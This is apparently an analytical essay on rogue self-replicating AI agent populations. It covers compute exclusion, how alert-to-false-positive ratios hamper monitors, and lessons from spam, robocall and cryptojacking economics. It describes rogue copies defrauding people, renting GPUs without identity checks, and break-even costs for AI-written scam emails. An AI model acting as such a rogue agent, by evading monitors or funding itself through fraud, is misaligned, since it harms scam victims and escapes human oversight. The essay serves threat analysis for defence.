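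One argument in an online forum debate about self-replicating AI was that the world could shut rogue agents out of most of the GPU supply. Their position would get worse over time, because companies would handle newer, better chips more carefully. A population that used more computing would also be easier to notice.

However, many GPUs are already in private hands, and some rental companies ask for little identification. One participant reported renting three eight-H100 servers in the previous week without any identity check. Three servers with the slightly newer H200 would run about 33 copies at the speed in the AA-AgentPerf benchmark. A rogue population could also move to countries with looser rules. Even so, exclusion could keep rogue agents to a small fraction of the world's GPUs without eliminating them.

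Excluding rogue agents would probably work better when they run large models than when they run small ones. Sellers could learn to monitor the multi-GPU servers that DeepSeek V4 Pro needs. But the smaller Qwen model can run on a gaming card, and nobody is likely to check the identity of everyone who buys one.

Halstead and Righetti asked about a policy that would give vetted defenders an unrestricted model four months before its developer publishes the weights. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate publication, but several respondents doubted that four months was enough. Four months would cover the time most users take to install patches, but not the 6–12 months that AI-tested software would take to replace existing software.

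### Larger but relatively weaker

A rogue population can grow and still shrink relative to the legitimate one. Suppose there are 1,000 rogue copies and 10 million legitimate ones. If the rogue population doubles while the legitimate population triples, there will be 2,000 rogue copies and 30 million legitimate ones, and the ratio of rogue to legitimate copies will fall from 1 per 10,000 to 1 per 15,000.

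Cheaper tokens don't change a rogue population's share of the tokens bought, because if everyone pays the same price, that share equals the population's share of the money spent. So a population on a fixed budget loses share whenever total spending rises, as spending at Vercel did in 2026.

Some harms depend on how many rogue copies there are, whatever their share of all AI. If each copy defrauds one person a week, 2,000 copies defraud twice as many people as 1,000, even if legitimate AI has grown faster. The number of machines attacked also rises with the number of copies. Data on software flaws show how a total can rise while a rate falls. Garrity counted 10% more exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The average flaw became less likely to be exploited, but defenders had more exploited flaws to deal with.

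A rogue population's share of the world's computing matters more for harms that involve competition. With a tiny share, it can't outbid other customers for GPUs, take over a market for AI work or keep up with leading companies in developing better AI. It would also struggle to overwhelm defenders with numbers, provided that enough of the legitimate copies work on defence rather than on other tasks, such as customer service.

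Rogue copies can also be harder to find when they make up a smaller share of all copies. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of rogue copies and wrongly flag one legitimate copy in 1,000. With 1,000 rogue copies and 10 million legitimate ones, it would produce 900 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 12 would be real. If the rogue population doubled and legitimate use tripled, it would produce 1,800 correct alerts and 30,000 false ones. About one alert in 18 would then be real, and staff would have almost three times as many to check. Defenders could use cheaper tokens to run a second automated check, but if a person still has to approve each shutdown and the number of staff stays the same, the removal rate would fall.

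## Did falling costs enlarge spam, robocalls and cryptojacking?

Low costs made spam and robocalls possible on an enormous scale, but both stopped growing even though they remained cheap. Cryptojacking, or mining cryptocurrency on hijacked machines, boomed for about a year and a half and then collapsed, even though the stolen computing still cost the criminals nothing. There is no rogue AI population to study, so these are some of the best available records of how changes in costs or returns affect automated abuse.

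### Spam

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of advertising by post at $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters. A spammer could hire someone to send a million emails for under $80, which is at least 3,000 times cheaper per message. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *The economics of spam* give a retail price of $60 per million emails and add that spammers with their own botnets (networks of hijacked computers) paid much less.

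To find out what the emails earned, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet named Storm. They changed the links in some of its emails to point to their own copy of the online pharmacy it was advertising. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no money. These are the results for 26 days in 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
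| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 purchases would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million emails. If the pharmacy kept half, as was common, the spammer would have earned $3.93 per million. This is the most the spammer could have paid to send a million emails without losing money, the same kind of break-even price as the one for rogue copies. At the retail price of almost $80 per million, the spammer would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves, since sending through their own botnet cost them little beyond maintenance.

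Once sending costs much less than $3.93 per million emails, further price cuts hardly raise profits, because even free sending could add no more than $3.93 per million. Any further gain has to come from more sales, which were hard to get because only one email in 12.4 million led to a purchase. Filters stopped most emails. In tests with the same campaign, about 0.007% of messages reached the inbox at Gmail, 0.002% at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. Storm was also running short of new people to contact, since its 347.6 million emails went to only 213.8 million different addresses.

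Cheap email did not reduce the cost of taking payment either. According to MIT CSAIL, spammers typically left the businesses whose products they advertised to deal with banks, and received only 30% to 50% of the money they brought in.

Total income from spam was small for such a large operation. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, or $548,000 a day. Kanich and colleagues cite an estimate of 120 billion spam emails a day. At that volume, average revenue would be about $4.60 per million emails, which is reasonably close to Storm's $7.86 given that the estimates come from different years.

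Rao and Reiley also estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times what spammers and merchants earned from it worldwide. If a rogue AI population did damage in the same proportion, one that took in $10,000 a day would cost everyone else about $1 million a day.

#### Where spam levelled off

The security company Kaspersky has tracked spam's share of email for many years. The table uses figures from its reports, including *Spam and phishing in 2019* and *Spam and phishing in 2020*. It also uses Kaspersky figures cited by TechCentral (2010), the World Economic Forum's *Where does the world's spam come from?* (2016) and the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Malware in spam email* (2020). The latest figure comes from Kaspersky (2026).

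| Period | Spam as a share of email |
|---|---|
| April–June 2010 | 84.4% |
| January–March 2013 | 66.5% |
| 2015 | About 55% |
| 2018 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 56.5% |
| 2020 | 50.4% |
| 2025 | 45.0% |

Spam's share of email may have fallen without any drop in its volume, because ordinary email may have grown faster. The Australian Institute of Criminology cites an estimate of 269 billion emails a day in 2017, of which 48.2% were spam. That makes about 130 billion spam emails a day, only slightly more than the estimate for 2008. Other companies put the share at about 85% by 2018, which would mean nearly 230 billion a day, roughly double the 2008 estimate.

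Volume is also an imperfect measure of success. Kanich and colleagues note that better filters forced spammers to send more emails. A rogue population could similarly respond to better defences by using more tokens to earn the same income.

Shutting down part of the spam supply reduced spam only briefly. On October 25, 2010, the Dutch police closed 143 command centres of Bredolab, a botnet that had included nearly 30 million computers. Kaspersky reported that spam's share of email fell by 8 to 9 percentage points immediately afterwards but then recovered. A population limited by customer demand should behave like this, because the remaining members can take over the income of those removed.

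### Robocalls

A robocall is an automated phone call that usually plays a recorded message. Internet telephony lets one computer place many calls at once, so each extra call costs very little. The rise in robocalls after 2017 is weak evidence of how falling prices affect the number of calls, because much of the fall in price probably came before the period in the table below, and there seems to be no public price series to compare with the call counts.

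Estimates of US robocall volume usually come from the YouMail Robocall Index, produced by a company that makes a call-blocking app. YouMail extrapolates from calls to its users, who numbered about 10 million when PolitiFact examined the method in *How many robocalls do Americans get each year?* The index counts legal calls, such as appointment reminders, as well as illegal ones.

| Year | US robocalls, billions |
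|---|---|
| 2016 | 29.1 |
| 2017 | 30.5 |
| 2018 | 47.8 |
| 2019 | 58.5 |
| 2020 | 45.9 |
| 2021 | 50.5 |
| 2024 | 52.8 |
| 2025 | 52.5 |

The number of robocalls doubled in three years and peaked at nearly 5.7 billion in October 2019. YouMail's *Americans Hit by Just Under 46 Billion Robocalls in 2020* (2021) attributes the drop in 2020 to pandemic lockdowns. YouMail's *U.S. Phones Were Hit by More Than 50 Billion Robocalls in 2021* (2022) reports that volumes rose again in 2021. They stayed between about 50 and 55 billion a year from 2021 to 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*.

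#### Authentication and enforcement

Congress responded to the peak with the TRACED Act of 2019, which aimed to deter illegal telemarketers and scammers, partly by requiring phone companies to introduce call authentication. The company where a call starts adds a digital signature to the caller's number, and the company that delivers the call can check whether someone has forged the number. The largest companies had to have this working by mid-2021.

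Total volumes don't show a clear effect, since Americans received more robocalls in 2025 than in 2021. Scam and telemarketing calls did decline, from 33.9 billion in 2019, or about 2.8 billion a month (YouMail data in AARP, 2020), to 2.13 billion in July 2026, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026). They fell by about a quarter, compared with 11% for all robocalls. Authentication and enforcement may have caused the decline, but so may better blocking apps or people no longer answering unknown numbers, and nobody seems to have separated these effects.

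YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) put 2026 volume about 13% below the previous year's, but by July the monthly total had returned to its July 2025 level. If the second half of 2026 matches the second half of 2025, the year's total will be roughly 49 billion calls, 16% below the peak.

On November 19, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Patrick Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, Fox, 2026). This resembles refusing to sell computing to rogue agents and has the same weakness, because a caller can look for another company to carry the calls.

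#### Fewer calls, larger losses

Estimated losses to phone scams nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021 while the number of robocalls fell, so the number of calls was a poor measure of the harm. The National Consumer Law Center and Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Scam Robocalls Tables* (2022) cites estimates by Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, of $10.5 billion in losses in 2019 and $29.8 billion in 2021. YouMail's count of robocalls fell by 14% over the same period.

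These estimates also suggest that the price of a call wasn't holding scammers back. Dividing the 2019 losses by YouMail's 25.9 billion scam calls gives about 41 cents per call. The true figure may be much lower, since Truecaller includes some scams by live callers and has a commercial interest in the problem. The number of calls is also uncertain, since the phone-data company TNS counted 106.8 billion unwanted robocalls in 2019, about three times YouMail's count of unwanted robocalls. But even if scammers earned only 4 cents per call, cutting the price of a call from, say, half a cent to a quarter of a cent would add little to their profits. They were more probably limited by a shortage of people to deceive and of phone companies willing to carry their calls.

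The equivalent for a rogue population would be an income of $12 a day and a running cost of perhaps $1. Further price cuts would then barely raise the number of copies.

### Cryptojacking

In September 2017, Coinhive released a short program that website owners could add to their pages to mine the cryptocurrency Monero on visitors' computers while the page was open. Coinhive kept 30% of the proceeds, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2019), and the website owner got the rest. Criminals soon began adding the program to sites they had hacked. They paid nothing for the computing, so their income depended on the number of visitors and the price of Monero.

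Coinhive's mining program spread quickly, and by November 2017 it was on more than 30,000 websites. *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) found that growth slowed when ad blockers and organisations began to block Coinhive's site. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, 2018) found mining programs on about one in 500 of the million most popular websites. The security company Symantec blocked about 16 million cryptojacking attempts in 2017 and 69 million in 2018.

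Returns then collapsed, and Coinhive closed on March 8, 2019. In an explanation quoted by SC Media, Coinhive said that Monero had lost over 85% of its value within a year and that its hash rate, a measure of mining power, had dropped by more than half after a change to Monero's software. The two falls together would have cut Coinhive's income by more than 90% if nothing else had changed.

About eight months after Coinhive closed, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, checked 2,770 websites that had been cryptojacking before the closure and found only 24 still mining. They then searched for other sites using the same programs as those 24, and found 632 active sites in all. SonicWall's *Cryptojacking Crumbles* reports that the cryptojacking attempts the company recorded fell by 78% in the second half of 2019.

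Rival services such as CoinIMP still existed (Malwarebytes, *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era*, 2019), but most websites didn't switch to them. Varlioglu and colleagues think mining had become too unprofitable. They cite a study that found mining earned more than advertising only if a visitor stayed for more than about five and a half minutes, which helps explain why many of the remaining miners were on free film sites.

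#### What happened when coin prices rose again

Before the closure, cryptojacking roughly followed the price of bitcoin. The Next Web (2019), using SonicWall's data, reported that both fell in late 2018 and rose from February 2019, with cryptojacking reaching 11.82 million attempts in March. In June, however, cryptojacking fell to its lowest level even though bitcoin reached its highest price of the year so far, according to SonicWall's *Cryptojacking in 2019* (2019).

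Mining probably fell even further than the number of attempts did. Of the 52.7 million attempts in the first half of 2019, at least 33.7 million involved Coinhive's program, which could no longer mine after March 8. About 7,000 websites still contained the program in September, so many of the later attempts were probably leftover code trying to contact a server that had been shut down. Rogue copies could cause a similar overcount if defenders cut off their access to a model but left the agent software running.

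A few months in 2019 are too short to show how criminals would respond to a lasting rise in prices. The evidence from those months is also mostly about browser mining, which relied heavily on Coinhive. Criminals who install mining software directly on hacked servers or routers don't need such a service. Malwarebytes still found several hundred hacked routers running miners in May 2019, though far fewer than before.

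Cryptojacking is the closest of the three cases to a rogue AI population running on hijacked machines or stolen AI accounts. Cryptojackers already got their computing for free, so the pace of growth depended on the value of the cryptocurrency they mined, not on cheaper computing. Cryptojacking then collapsed suddenly because about 81% of the sites doing it had relied on one supplier, Coinhive. A rogue population that relied on one provider or one way of earning money could disappear just as quickly.

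### Tools that don't reinvest or choose their targets

The operators of spam software, robocall systems and mining programs can spend the money they make on anything. A rogue population could spend its entire surplus on new copies, so it might reach its ceiling much sooner than spam did. Reinvestment wouldn't necessarily raise that ceiling, though. If Storm's owners had spent all their profits on sending more emails, the extra emails would mostly have reached the same filters and the same few buyers.

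Storm did grow through spam. Kanich and colleagues also tracked two campaigns meant to trick people into installing the botnet's software. About 124 million emails led 541 people to run a harmless substitute, or one person for every 229,000 emails. The researchers estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers a day to the whole botnet. But Storm's owners ran the campaigns, and the new computers didn't have to earn anything to keep running.

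These tools also can't look for better targets or change their methods when something stops working. After Coinhive closed, a person had to install another program on websites that had used it. Shutting down one supplier would be less effective against an agent, because it might find or write a replacement itself.

An agent could also research each person before writing to them, and token prices would then matter again. The table shows how often an email would need to produce a sale to cover its token costs. It assumes the agent reads 1,000 tokens about each person, writes a 500-token email, and earns the same $49 per sale as Storm's spammers. Storm's own costs are unknown, so the first row gives its actual sales rate.

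| | Token cost per million emails | Emails per sale |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam | None | 12.4 million (measured) |
| Emails by GPT-6 Luna | $350 | 139,000 (to break even) |
| Emails by Claude Opus 5.5 | $14,000 | 3,500 (to break even) |

An agent using Luna would therefore have to be about 90 times as persuasive as Storm, and one using Opus about 3,600 times. Each time token prices halved, the agent could break even with half as many sales, so methods that had been too expensive would become profitable. Spam levelled off because sending it was already almost free, but the volume of messages that still cost money to write might keep growing as prices fall.

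There is little evidence yet of how well such messages work. Kaspersky says generative AI now lets attackers personalise phishing emails at scale with minimal effort. It also recorded a 15% rise in malicious and unwanted attachments in 2025, but does not say how much of the rise was due to AI. The 2,797 spam emails in Bottleneck Labs' test earned nothing, but that is far too few to judge by. At Storm's success rate, it would take about 4,400 such tests to expect one sale. Even agents that sold enough on average to cover the cost of using Opus would have sold nothing in almost half of such tests.
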